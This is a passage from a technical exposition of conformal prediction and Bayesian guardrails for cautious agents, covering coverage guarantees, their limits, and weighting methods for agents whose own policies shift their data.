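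They tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten actions and up to 25 turns. Each action has ten known yes-or-no features. A hidden list determines which features count toward the reward, and an action's average reward is the number of those features it has. If a reward exceeds a set level, the bandit explodes and the game ends, so the actions with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts with equal weight on each.

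Over 10,000 games, the results depended heavily on α. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, it performed much like a simpler guardrail that uses the weighted average of all the models' harm probabilities. Compared with that guardrail, it sometimes had more deaths and less reward, and sometimes fewer deaths and more reward.

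So the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious set to a plain average. But the game favoured averaging because it drew the hidden list from the agent's prior, which makes the averaged probability exactly right given the agent's information. A cautious set should help more when the prior is a poor guide, which this experiment didn't test.

The guarantee was also weak over most of the range of α. Each list had a prior weight of about 0.001, so 95% confidence in keeping the true one requires α below about 0.00005, which is at the very cautious end of the range. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

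A guardrail that uses the correct probability of harm on each turn can still allow a high total risk. One guardrail in the test used the true probability, and at C = 0.1 many of its games still ended in an explosion. An agent that takes a 10% risk of dying on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of dying overall.

### What each approach assumes

| | Conformal prediction | Models kept by posterior weight |
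|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Past and new cases are exchangeable | The prior gives weight w to the true model |
| The set contains | Outcomes | Models |
| Guarantee | Misses a new outcome with probability at most α | Ever drops the true model with probability at most δ |
| The agent's own choices | Can break the assumption | Leave the bound intact |
| A poor predictor or prior | Makes the sets larger | Weakens the guarantee |
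| Computation | Usually light | Often infeasible |

Giving a far-fetched model a low prior weight stops it from blocking every action, but also weakens or removes the agent's protection if that model is true. With a cut-off of 0.0005, the agent drops the true model with probability at most 5% if that model's prior weight is 0.01. The limit rises to 50% at a prior weight of 0.001, and there is no guarantee at 0.0005 or less. At most 100 models can have a prior weight of 0.01, so the designer can't solve this by giving every model a high weight.

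If the true model isn't on the list, the weights can be badly misleading. Suppose half of all deliveries are late and the agent considers only two models, with late rates of 40% and 60%. Bengio and colleagues show that in such a case the weights never converge, and each model's weight comes close to 1 infinitely often. Posterior weights can't reveal a bad list by themselves because they always add up to 1, but the simulation tests in the last section can do so by rejecting every model.

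The Bayesian guarantee is much stronger over time, since a single bound holds for any number of decisions. To have a 95% chance of covering the outcome in all of 1,000 decisions, an agent with conformal sets could use α = 0.00005 for each one, which requires at least 19,999 calibration cases. But the Bayesian guarantee covers the true model rather than the outcome, and an agent that knows the true model can still get a bad outcome, as in the exploding bandit.

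### Can an agent update a conformal set?

A Bayesian agent also has beliefs that it can revise and combine as it learns. Datta, Polson and colleagues argue in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) that conformal sets can't serve as such beliefs.

Datta and colleagues prove that when the usual error score pools cases with different amounts of noise, the interval for one type of case can change with the mix of cases, even if nothing about that type has changed. Suppose the courier firm's errors follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes on local jobs and 10 on cross-town jobs. With plenty of data and a 90% target, calibrating on an even mix gives every job an interval of about ±13 minutes, while calibrating on 90% local jobs gives about ±9. This is a fair criticism of that score, but dividing each error by the standard deviation for its type of job removes the problem in this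 example.

Their more basic objection is about updating. Suppose one delivery has taken a certain time, and the firm treats the conformal ranks as beliefs about the next. Whatever the first time was, it then believes that the second delivery has a 50% chance of taking longer. This sounds harmless, but no ordinary probability distribution over exchangeable deliveries without ties allows it:

1. Let q be the probability that the first delivery takes over 60 minutes. By the rule, the first takes over 60 minutes and the second takes longer still with probability q/2.
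2. The order of exchangeable deliveries doesn't matter, so the same holds with the two swapped.
3. In both cases both deliveries take over 60 minutes. This therefore happens with probability at least q, which means that whenever one delivery takes over 60 minutes, so does the other.
4. The same reasoning works for any number of minutes. The two deliveries must then always take exactly the same time, which contradicts the rule.

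Datta and colleagues draw on a 1975 theorem by the statisticians Lane and Sudderth for the general case. Weaker rules of probability permit such beliefs at every sample size, but someone who holds them can accept a series of bets that each look favourable and together guarantee a loss.

The reply is that conformal prediction's 50% guarantee is an average over both the first and second deliveries, not a guarantee for each particular first time. Across all such pairs, the second delivery does take longer half the time. Datta and colleagues accept this, writing that conformal prediction doesn't force anyone to treat its ranks as beliefs and that their theorem does not affect marginal coverage.

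The objection still matters to an agent that wants to reuse its sets. Suppose a 90% set runs from 28 to 52 minutes and the parcel hasn't arrived after 45. The set gives no probability that it will arrive in the next seven minutes. The firm can compute a new set from only the past deliveries in its calibration data that were still out at 45 minutes, if enough remain. Combining sets is just as awkward, because the overlap of two 90% sets from different data may contain the outcome only 80% of the time. A Bayesian agent would update one distribution in both situations.

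Datta and colleagues also prove that reducing data to ranks loses information that matters in some decision problems. This is compatible with Kiyani and colleagues' result that well-designed sets lose nothing, because that result holds for one particular objective.

Cella and Martin's test of a Bayesian model showed that beliefs an agent can update are not necessarily accurate. Datta and colleagues recommend using a probability model for updating and planning, with conformal prediction as a final check before acting. That check depends on exchangeability, which the agent's planning can break.

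## Objections: what average coverage leaves out

Even when the agent's planning leaves exchangeability intact, a final conformal check guarantees a success rate only on average over all cases, but the agent has to act in particular cases. Critics of conformal prediction base much of their argument on this weakness.

### Full coverage of the routine cases

Suppose a hospital program either gives a patient the standard dose of a drug or refers the patient to a doctor. It predicts the level of the drug in the blood after the dose, and a level above 20 is toxic. Nine patients in ten have healthy kidneys, and for them the prediction is never off by more than 2. The others have impaired kidneys, clear the drug slowly and end up 8 above the prediction. If the threshold is 2, the sets contain the true level for every healthy patient and for no impaired one, so coverage is

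0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%.

If the program predicts a level of 15 for everyone, every set runs from 13 to 17. The program gives everyone the dose, and every impaired patient reaches a toxic level of 23. The hospital could audit overall coverage for years and still find the promised 90%.

Split conformal prediction can easily produce this result. When exactly 10% of patients are impaired, the threshold is either about 2 or 8, depending on which patients happen to be in the calibration set. When 8% are impaired, about 99% of calibration sets of 1,000 patients give a threshold of 2 or less.

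A group that makes up a share g of all cases can have a miss rate as high as α/g, or 100% if g is below α. At α = 0.1, a group containing half of all cases can have a miss rate of 20%, and a group containing a tenth of all cases can have a miss rate of 100%. Dangerous cases often have above-average miss rates because they are rare, so the predictor has few examples to learn from and the common cases largely determine the threshold.

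### The algorithm's record and the case at hand

Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in a series of blog posts that marginal coverage is often of little use, because people want coverage for the situation in front of them. In his words, conformal prediction's guarantees conflate "the probability the algorithm is correct with the probability the prediction is correct". Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) summarises his argument and replies to it.

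He also complains that researchers value the guarantee even when the set is useless, and points out that two data points are enough for 95% coverage. That is true, but with two calibration cases the set is the whole outcome space, and a smaller set requires at least 19 cases.

The complaint is part of a wider doubt about statistics. In *The Actuary's Final Word*, Recht (2025) asks when people can estimate an individual's chances by counting what happened to others in the same class. Conformal prediction relies on this kind of counting, and it goes wrong in the hospital program because the class mixes two sorts of patient.

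Hullman accepts these limitations but disagrees with Recht's conclusion. She argues that no method captures all the uncertainty in a prediction, so we have to ask how people use the sets and what they would use instead. A hurried doctor who sees three possible skin conditions may consider one that a single best guess would have left out. When software uses the sets directly, she finds it hard to argue that they are no better than ignoring uncertainty.

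Hullman says she doesn't know how much a coverage guarantee adds to a plain list of the model's top few guesses. In a comment under her post, researchers describe a preregistered randomised trial in which people labelled more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. Since both groups had the guarantee, the benefit must have come from something else, most likely from conformal sets growing when the model is unsure.

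People also misread the sets. Hullman (2024), in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, notes that the sets appeal to doctors because they resemble the lists of candidate diagnoses doctors already draw up. But a doctor's list is about one patient, while the coverage rate is an average over many. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, also warn against reading the coverage rate as "personalized" and describe the link between coverage guarantees and a decision maker's goals as unclear.

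One of their objections is that a set doesn't rank its members. Suppose a doctor should treat for pneumonia whenever its probability is above 20%. One patient has a 55% probability of flu and a 43% probability of pneumonia, while another has probabilities of 93% and 5%. Both may get the set {flu, pneumonia}, although the doctor should treat only the first for pneumonia. Kiyani and colleagues' theorem partly answers this objection, because a set designed around the agent's payoffs can contain all the information the agent needs if it wants the highest payoff floor. But a doctor who wants the best average result still needs the probabilities.

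In *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, Cherian answers Recht on a different point, the averaging over calibration sets. He compares the conformal threshold, the 91st smallest of 100 scores, with a naive threshold, the 90th smallest. On average, the naive threshold covers 89.1% of new cases and the conformal one covers 90.1%. This correction of one percentage point makes the guarantee exact, but it is small compared with the variation between calibration sets described in the first section. Cherian concludes that the real value of split conformal prediction comes from the choice of score and from keeping the calibration data separate.

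The correction matters for extreme thresholds and small samples, which a cautious agent often works with. With 100 scores and α = 0.01, the naive threshold misses 1.98% of new cases on average, while the conformal threshold misses 0.99%.

Recht's last objection is that agents can often repair their mistakes. When they have several chances, he writes, "it almost doesn't matter if your prediction bands were correct". The statistician Andrew Gelman replied under Hullman's post that this depends on the stakes, because an agent can keep adapting over many small decisions but not when it faces a single large one. He gives the example of a candidate forecast to win 49% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Reporting only that the candidate will lose would be terrible, because the chance of winning is still about 37%. Another commenter added that after a wrong diagnosis, the remaining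 treatments are usually worse than the original ones.

Recht's point is a good reason for an agent with a unanimity rule to apply it only to actions that are hard to undo. If the courier program can easily reassign a late parcel, it gains little by refusing every job that might run late.

### When the agent acts in one case out of five

The agent's own decisions can also concentrate the misses in the cases where it acts. Suppose a lender's program receives 1,000 loan applications and lends only when the conformal set is {repays}. For 800 applications, the set contains both "repays" and "defaults", so it can't miss, and the program declines. For the other 200, the set is {repays}, and 100 of those borrowers default because they are fraudsters with polished applications. The sets contain the true outcome in 900 of the 1,000 cases, which meets a 90% coverage target, but half of the loans default.

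The general limit follows from the definition of conditional probability:

P(miss | act) = P(miss and act)/P(act) ≤ α/P(act).

With α = 0.1, the set can miss the truth in up to 10% of all cases. If the agent acts in only 20% of cases and every miss falls among them, the set is wrong for up to half of the agent's actions. The unanimity rule makes misses more likely to fall there, because the agent acts only when the set contains no bad outcome. If the set omits a bad outcome that is about to occur, the agent may act when it would otherwise have refused.

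The guarantee still limits bad loans to at most 10% of all applications, which may be enough for a lender with a fixed number of applicants. But easy refusals raise the average coverage, which leaves room for more misses among the loans the lender makes. Suppose another 1,000 people apply, all so plainly unable to repay that the set is always {defaults} and always right. Coverage of 90% now allows 200 misses, so all 200 loans could go bad.

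Lowering α does not necessarily solve the problem either. At α = 0.02, the limit is 10% if the program still lends to one in five applicants. But a smaller α gives larger sets, which may lead the program to lend to fewer applicants. If it lends to only one in twenty, the limit is 40%.

A reader of Hullman's post raised the same concern about sets with a single member, whose accuracy can be well below 1 − α. Hullman suggested that a system could withhold very small sets from its users. An agent that needs unanimity can't ignore its small sets, because they are often the only ones that let it act.

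### Why no method covers every situation

No distribution-free method can guarantee conditional coverage, an obvious remedy, and still give informative sets if the situation includes a continuous measurement, so that no exact situation recurs. Conditional coverage means that P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every situation x. Vladimir Vovk (2012) proved the impossibility, as did Lei and Wasserman (2014) in *Distribution-free prediction bands for non-parametric regression*. The idea is that the agent can't rule out a surprise where it has no data.

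1. Pick a situation x and any outcome y*, however far-fetched. Draw a region around x so small that only one case in a million falls inside it.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the real one outside the region. Inside it, the outcome is always y*.
3. Since the method has 90% conditional coverage in every world, its set for x must contain y* at least 90% of the time in the second world.
4. There is a 99.9% chance that none of 1,000 past cases falls in the region, so the method almost always sees the same data in both worlds. In the real world, too, its set for x must contain y* at least 89.9% of the time.
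5. Shrinking the region brings this figure as close to 90% as one likes.

Because y* could be anything, for almost every x the set must contain each possible outcome with probability at least 90%. If outcomes can be any number, the set's expected length is infinite. An agent that follows the unanimity rule would then almost never act, since nearly any action has some conceivable outcome that counts against it.

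One method achieves conditional coverage without any data. It rolls a ten-sided die, returns the empty set on a 1, and returns the whole outcome space otherwise. It covers the truth 90% of the time in every situation, and the theorem shows that distribution-free methods can do essentially no better. Recht makes the related complaint that forecasters can achieve every form of calibration by bookkeeping.

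Stronger assumptions can guarantee coverage in every situation. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) give ordinary linear regression as an example in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. If the average outcome is a linear function of the situation and the errors always follow the same bell curve, the textbook prediction interval has exact coverage in every situation. The guarantee no longer holds if the relationship isn't linear or the errors are more spread out in some situations than in others.

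Lei and Wasserman's method always has a weaker kind of finite-sample guarantee. If the distribution is smooth enough, its prediction sets also converge to the sets you would choose if you knew the distribution.

A weaker goal is to reach the target coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of cases. Since the error rate in a group with share g is at most α/g, running ordinary conformal prediction at the stricter level αδ is enough. In 2021, Rina Foygel Barber and co-authors proved that a method can't do much better if it must cover every such group without knowing which ones matter. For 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases, the level is 0.01 and the agent needs at least 99 calibration cases. If the groups can be as small as a hundredth of cases, it needs at least 999.

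The larger sets also have a drawback. At a level of 0.01, the hospital program's threshold rises to 8, so every set runs from 7 to 23. This protects the impaired patients, but only because the program now refuses the dose to everyone.

### Every valid method is already conformal

Universality results show that switching to another distribution-free method would not avoid these problems, provided the method ignores the order of the past cases. If such a method produces prediction sets with 90% coverage whenever the cases are exchangeable, then some conformal predictor has the same guarantee, and its sets are always contained in the method's sets.

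1. Put any n + 1 cases in a bag and draw them in random order. The resulting sequence is exchangeable, so the rule must cover the last case in at least 90% of the orders.
2. Let each case take a turn as the new one, with the rest as past cases. By step 1, the rule misses at most 10% of the n + 1 cases.
3. Give a case a score of 1 if the rule misses it on its turn and 0 otherwise. Now run full conformal prediction with this score.
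4. A candidate outcome inside the rule's set scores 0. Every case scores at least that much, so the candidate stays. A candidate outside the set scores 1, and at most 10% of the cases score as high, so conformal prediction drops it.

The two methods give the same set, so the rule is a form of conformal prediction. Tibshirani and colleagues derive universality from a classical fact about hypothesis tests, that a test valid for all exchangeable distributions must be valid for each bag separately. They also show that coverage doesn't require a score that ignores order, and that such a score only makes the computation easier.

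Assuming independent draws from one distribution is stronger than assuming exchangeability, but it offers an agent only limited gains, as Vovk (2025) shows in *Universality of conformal prediction under the assumption of randomness*.

A critic who finds the average guarantee too weak must therefore add assumptions or ask for coverage of something more specific. A method that stays distribution-free can improve only its score. Tibshirani and colleagues identify the best score as the inverse of the conditional density of the outcome given the situation. This score gives the smallest sets on average among all methods that are valid for exchangeable data.

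However, the smallest sets are not the safest. Suppose the courier firm knows that its prediction errors follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes on the 90% of jobs that are local and 20 minutes on cross-town jobs.

| Sets with 90% coverage overall | Local jobs | Cross-town jobs | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest on average | ±9.2 minutes, 94% covered | ±16.1 minutes, 58% covered | 9.9 minutes |
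| Equal coverage | ±8.2 minutes, 90% covered | ±32.9 minutes, 90% covered | 10.7 minutes |

Each minute of width covers more probability where errors are small, so the sets with the smallest average width put that width on the predictable jobs. They miss the outcome on 42% of the noisy jobs, where a cautious agent most needs protection. A researcher who compares methods only by coverage and average size would still prefer these sets.

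In *Marginally Useful*, Cotton (2026) objects to the common shortcut of pooling the errors from all situations and attaching the same error distribution to every prediction. He shows that this carries a penalty in logarithmic score, a measure of how much probability a forecast gave to what happened, and that no amount of data or tuning reduces the penalty. Cotton doesn't dispute the coverage guarantee. The penalty comes from pooling, so a firm can avoid it by letting the error distribution depend on the situation.

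### Coverage for chosen groups and shifts

The impossibility result applies to a method that must cover every situation. Covering a short list of groups is much easier. The hospital can sort its calibration patients by kidney function and compute a separate threshold for each group. Cases within a group are exchangeable, so the usual proof gives 90% coverage in each group. The sets run from 13 to 17 for patients with healthy kidneys, who get the dose, and from 7 to 23 for those with impaired kidneys, whom the program refers to a doctor.

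Group coverage also protects against changes in the mix of groups, because coverage of 90% in each group means 90% in any mixture of them. The courier firm in the first section lost almost all its coverage when its program switched from local jobs to cross-town ones. Separate thresholds for the two kinds of job would have kept coverage at 90%, as long as the cross-town jobs the program chose were like the cross-town jobs on record.

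Calibrating separately for each group takes more data, as Hullman and colleagues point out. If a tenth of jobs are cross-town on average, a sample of 99 past jobs has about a one in three chance of containing fewer than the nine cross-town jobs that a 90% set needs. The cross-town set then has to include every possible outcome. Twenty yes-or-no features define more than a million groups, and nobody has nine past cases for each of them.

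Isaac Gibbs, Cherian and Emmanuel Candès, in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, let groups overlap and share data. In their approach the threshold varies with features of the situation. For every nonnegative weighting w in a class chosen beforehand, the sets satisfy

E[w(X) × 1{Y ∈ C(X)}] ≥ (1 − α) E[w(X)],

where 1{…} is 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't. If w is 1 inside a group and 0 outside, this is coverage for the group. If w makes night-time jobs count three times as much as day-time ones, it is coverage in a world where their relative frequency has tripled. One set of thresholds handles every shift in the class, and the agent doesn't have to know which one will occur. The designer still can't include every possible weighting, because that would amount to conditional coverage and bring back the infinite sets.

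All these methods require someone to name the right features. If nobody records kidney function, the hospital can't identify the group that needs protection. Overall coverage looks fine, and so does coverage by age, sex or ward if kidney problems are equally common in each.

### Coverage for the chosen action

For a selective agent, the natural groups are its own decisions. Action-conditional coverage requires

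P(Y ∈ C(X) | a(X) = a) ≥ 1 − α for every action a,

where a(X) is the action that the agent chooses. In the lending example, at most 20 of the 200 loans could then rest on a set that missed. Zheng and Jin note that Zhu and colleagues study this kind of coverage in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* for problems where the action doesn't influence the outcome.

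This problem arises because the decisions depend on the sets. An agent can avoid it by fixing a decision rule on separate data and then calibrating only on past cases where that rule picks the same action as in the new case. These cases are exchangeable with the new one, so the set for the proposed action has the right coverage. But if the agent then uses the new sets to veto some proposals, it is again selecting cases based on the sets, and the coverage may not hold for the proposals it keeps. Suppose the rule proposes 200 loans, the new sets miss the true outcome 20 times, and the agent approves only the 40 loans with the set {repays}. All 20 misses can be among those 40, so half the approved loans can again default.

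An agent that wants to keep its veto can include the veto in the decision rule before testing the rule. It then uses Learn then Test, with the loss for acting and abstaining from the section on expected loss, to limit the error rate among the actions it doesn't veto. Either way, rare actions need a lot of data. If the rule picks an action once in a thousand cases, collecting the nine cases required for 90% coverage takes about 9,000 records.

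When each action leads to its own outcome, Zheng and Jin require policy-coupled coverage, which applies only to the action that max-min picks from the sets. Universal coverage, which requires the same for every policy, is strictly stronger, but they prove that the best achievable payoff floor is the same under both. Any sets with policy-coupled coverage can be given universal coverage by replacing, in each situation, the sets for all the unchosen actions with the whole outcome space. This can only lower the floors of those actions, so max-min makes the same choice with the same floor. Any other policy either picks the same action, which has the same set as before, or picks another action, whose set now contains every outcome, so every policy has coverage of at least 1 − α.

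The stronger guarantee requires nothing extra in this argument because the sets for unchosen actions no longer contain any information. The guarantee doesn't help an agent that wants to know how a rejected action would have turned out.

Policy-coupled coverage also does not solve the problem of selective action, because it averages over acting and waiting. If waiting has a known payoff, its set never misses, so all the permitted misses can occur when the agent acts. At α = 0.1, an agent that acts in a fifth of cases can therefore have sets that miss half the time it acts. To prevent this, it would need coverage of Y(a) among the cases where its policy chooses a. That requires past cases where the old policy took a and the new one would too. If the old policy chose at random among four actions, it would have taken a in only about a quarter of the cases where the new policy would. If the new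 policy takes a in a fifth of cases, about one record in twenty is usable, so getting even the minimum of nine would take about 180 records.

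## When the agent knows how its own policy shifts the data

Calibrating only on records where the old and new policies agree discards most of the records. An agent can use all of them, with unequal weights, if the outcome distribution for a given situation and action stays fixed and the agent knows the probabilities with which its old and new policies choose each action. A program that chooses partly at random and logs its probabilities can meet the second condition exactly, so this is the most favourable case for an agent whose choices change its data.

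### Weighting the old cases

Statisticians call such a change covariate shift: some inputs become more common and others rarer, while each input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal prediction to it. For an agent the input is the situation together with the action. If situations arrive as they did before, the weight of a case is the likelihood ratio

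w = (probability of its action under the new policy) / (probability of its action under the old policy).

The proof of coverage follows the earlier one, with a change in how likely each case is to be the new one.

1. Put the n calibration cases and the new case, with its true outcome, in a bag, and forget which is which.
2. If case i is the new one, the new policy chose its action and the old policy chose all the others. Compared with a world in which the old policy chose every action, this multiplies the probability of the data by wᵢ.
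3. Everything else about the data is equally probable whichever case is new. Case i is therefore the new one with probability wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ₊₁).
4. So the new score is a draw from the n + 1 scores in the bag with these probabilities. It is at or below their weighted (1 − α) quantile with probability at least 1 − α.
5. The agent doesn't know the new score, so it treats that score as infinite. This can only raise the threshold.

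The agent sorts the calibration scores and adds up their weights, starting from the smallest score. The threshold is the first score at which the running total reaches a fraction 1 − α of the total weight, which includes the new case's weight. If the running total never reaches that fraction, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every outcome. When all the weights are equal, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

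Suppose the courier program used to choose between bicycle and van by coin toss, and has 50 records of each. Its new policy sends 90% of parcels by van. The weights are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for bicycle records and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for van records, so the calibration weights add up to 10 + 90 = 100. If the next parcel goes by van, its weight brings the total to 101.8, and the threshold is the first score at which the running total of weights reaches 90% of that, or 91.62.

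Suppose also that the predictor's errors are always larger for vans than for bicycles. The bicycle records contribute 10 toward the 91.62, so the program must add 46 of the 50 van records to reach it. The threshold is the 46th smallest van error, which covers about 90% of van deliveries. Ordinary conformal prediction would use the 91st smallest of all 100 errors, which is the 41st smallest van error and would cover about 80% of van deliveries and 82% of all deliveries under the new policy.

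Tibshirani and colleagues saw a similar loss of coverage in a test on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They calibrated on a quarter of the data and resampled the test cases so that some kinds of input became more common. At a 90% target, averaged over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases and the weighted version 90.8%. When they estimated the weights with a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones, coverage was 91.0%.

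### The shrinking sample

Unequal weights waste data. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

In the courier example, the effective sample size is 100²/(50 × 0.04 + 50 × 3.24) = 10,000/164, or about 61. The program's threshold, computed from 100 records, is therefore about as reliable as one computed from 61 records of the new policy. The standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets rises from about 3 percentage points to nearly 4. In the wing test, weighted coverage varied more from split to split than ordinary coverage did without a shift. When Tibshirani and colleagues cut the ordinary method's calibration set to the effective sample size, the two varied by the same amount.

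A larger change of policy can leave too few usable records to rule out any outcome. Suppose the old policy used a drone with probability 0.01, and one of its 100 records is a drone flight. The new policy always uses the drone, so that record has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100 and the other 99 have a weight of 0. The next delivery also has a weight of 100, which is half the total. At α = 0.1, the calibration scores need at least 90% of the total weight to exclude any outcome. They have only 50%, so the set contains every possible outcome.

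This is sensible behaviour for a cautious agent. Under the unanimity rule, after one drone flight it will switch to the drone only if the drone beats the status quo in every possible outcome. The agent doesn't need to be told that drones are unfamiliar, because the weights follow from its own action probabilities.

The calibration weights add up to n on average, so a new case with weight w has roughly w/(n + w) of the total weight. With 100 records and α = 0.1, the threshold is finite only if w is below about 11. Raising the drone's probability from 1% to 11% gives it a weight of 11, which is just within this limit, but the threshold is then the largest recorded error. Always using the drone would take at least nine recorded flights, or about 900 deliveries under the old policy. If the old policy never used the drone, the weight is undefined and more records from that policy don't help.

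The new case's share of the weight also limits how tightly coverage can be bounded from above. Without ties, ordinary conformal coverage exceeds its target by at most 1/(n + 1). Tibshirani and colleagues doubt that the weighted version has a useful upper bound without further assumptions, since one case can carry a large part of the weight. Weighted sets can therefore be much larger than the target requires.

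### When the new policy comes from the same records

The weights above treat the new policy as fixed in advance. But a learning agent usually derives its new policy from its records, often the same ones it would like to calibrate on. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) named this feedback covariate shift. The paper was motivated by protein engineering, where engineers train a model on measured proteins and then use it to propose new ones.

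Step 2 of the proof fails here because if a different case had been the new one, the agent would have had different records and learned a different policy. The weight of case i must therefore use the policy the agent would have learned if case i were the new case and the actual new case were among the records.

An example with two cases shows the difference. An agent chooses its first action, A or B, by tossing a coin. After a good result it repeats the action with probability 90%, and after a bad result it switches with probability 90%. Suppose it tried A, got a good result, and now happens to pick B. To build its prediction set, it considers each possible result for B and compares the two possible orders of the cases.

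| Candidate result for B | Chance of picking B after A | Chance of picking A after B | Weight of the new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Bad | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The probabilities of the coin toss and of the results are the same in both orders, so they cancel. The agent needs only its own choice probabilities and doesn't have to know how good either action is.

Ordinary weights would treat the policy learned from A's good result as fixed. That policy picks B 10% of the time, so the new case would have a weight of 10% for both candidates. At α = 0.1, the agent could then drop "good" from the set because of a single old record, whereas the correct weight of 50% keeps it in.

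The agent in the first section always started with A, switched after a bad result and never randomised. For that agent the reverse order has probability zero, so the new case gets all the weight and the set contains every possible outcome. Reweighting can't turn the agent's earlier experience into evidence about the action it has just switched to.

Computing the correct weights can require training many models, because the weights depend on the candidate outcome. With 384 records and a grid of 111 candidate outcomes, as in one of Fannjiang and colleagues' experiments, the agent would have to train 385 × 111 = 42,735 models for one prediction set. For some models, including ridge regression (a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small), each prediction is a linear function of the candidate outcome, so 385 fits are enough.

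Splitting the data is a solution that takes less computation. If the agent learns its policy from one part of the records and calibrates on the other, the policy doesn't depend on the calibration cases, so ordinary weights are valid again. This leaves fewer records for both learning and calibration.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 fluorescent proteins whose brightness other researchers had already measured. In each trial they drew between 96 and 384 proteins, fitted a ridge regression, and picked a new protein with probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness), so a larger λ favors proteins with high predictions more strongly. With a 90% target for blue brightness and 2,000 trials per setting, coverage never exceeded 92.4%, so the sets were about as small as the guarantee allows. At λ = 6, the largest value tested, many sets based on 96 or 192 proteins still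 spanned the collection's whole range of brightness. Ordinary weights, which have no guarantee here, often gave larger sets than the correct weights, so they were conservative in this test.

A second test used far more data, with over eight million measured variants of the shell of a virus that doctors use to carry genes into cells. Fannjiang and colleagues split the data and used 10,000 variants for calibration. Coverage was very close to 90% at every setting. Almost no sets were infinite for λ up to 4, but at λ = 7, the boldest policy, more than 17% were infinite even with that many calibration variants.

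### Many rounds, and any distribution at all

An agent that keeps learning has a harder problem. After several rounds its records come from several policies, each learned from what came before, so no single ratio describes them. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, solve this in principle with a formula that was already implicit in the 2019 proof. Let f be the joint probability density of all n + 1 cases in a given order. Then

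P(case i is the new one, given the bag) = (sum of f over all orders that end with case i) / (sum of f over all orders).

This is the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for every joint distribution with a density. The agent uses these probabilities as weights and proceeds as before, and the coverage guarantee follows. If the cases are exchangeable, every order has the same density and every weight is 1/(n + 1). Under covariate shift, the sums reduce to the likelihood ratios. On this view, exchangeability makes the weights easy to compute, but conformal prediction doesn't need it to be valid.

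The theorem guarantees coverage but not a useful set, since a set that contains everything also has coverage. The agent must also know f, even though conformal prediction was attractive mainly because it didn't require knowing the distribution. The number of orders is (n + 1) factorial, which is about 3.6 million when n + 1 is 10 and over two billion billion when it is 20.

Knowing f is the smaller obstacle for an agent that shifts its own data. The density is the product of the probabilities that the agent chose each input, given its history at the time, and the probabilities of each outcome given its input. The outcome probabilities are the same in every order, so they cancel, as in the table above, and only the agent's own choice probabilities remain.

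The exact weights are still hard to compute. With 32 randomly chosen starting records and a policy that ignores the order of its data, the weights after five further decisions involve about 33 × 34 × 35 × 36 × 37, or 52 million, terms. After ten decisions, the number is about 5 quadrillion. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the last d decisions. With d = 3, the weights after ten decisions involve about 69,000 terms. The theorem covers only exact weights, so the support for this version is experimental.

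They tested it on the fluorescent proteins, now with repeated rounds of choosing, measuring and refitting. With 32 starting proteins, ridge regression and d = 2, coverage stayed above the target at all five steps, averaged over 1,000 runs. With the one-round weights of Fannjiang and colleagues, coverage fell below the target at the second, third and fourth steps. With a small neural network and ten steps, d = 3 was enough to maintain coverage, and d = 4 gave almost the same results. Some intervals were infinite, which Prinster and colleagues take as a sign that the agent was choosing too aggressively.

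A longer test used active learning, in which an agent picks the cases it is least certain about and asks for their outcomes. With d = 3, coverage held over 70 steps on every dataset, averaged over 350 runs, but it did not hold with the other methods. The intervals also narrowed as records accumulated. Leaving out the older factors did little harm in these tests, but it could do more for an agent whose early choices matter more.

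In a further experiment, Prinster and colleagues limited how strongly the agent could favour any one input. The intervals then stayed finite and coverage held. This suggests that an agent could use calibration to decide how far to change its policy, instead of changing it first and then finding out how wide the sets have become.

### Why an agent can't simply pick the policy with the best sets

The obvious way to do this is to compute sets for several candidate policies and adopt the boldest one whose sets look acceptable. Fannjiang and colleagues similarly suggest that engineers compare the sets at different values of λ and choose a value that balances high predictions against uncertainty, such as 4 or 5 for the virus shells.

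*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster et al.) points out that using the sets this way invalidates their guarantee. The weights are valid for a policy chosen independently of the calibration scores. If the agent picks a policy after looking at the calibration results, the policy depends on those results in a way that the weights don't account for.

The selection also favours policies that look good by chance on the calibration data. In the section on expected loss, conformal risk control picked one of 10,000 bad settings for the same reason. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, and it arises even when every estimate is correct on average.

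In principle, the 2024 theorem applies to this agent too, because it holds for any joint distribution. The agent could work out which policy it would have picked under every reordering of its data, then recompute the sets with the correct weights. But the policy might no longer be acceptable under the new sets, and if the agent picked another, it would have to recompute them again. Zheng and Jin's policy-coupled coverage avoids this loop by fixing the policy on separate data before calibrating.

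### A cap on how far the policy may move

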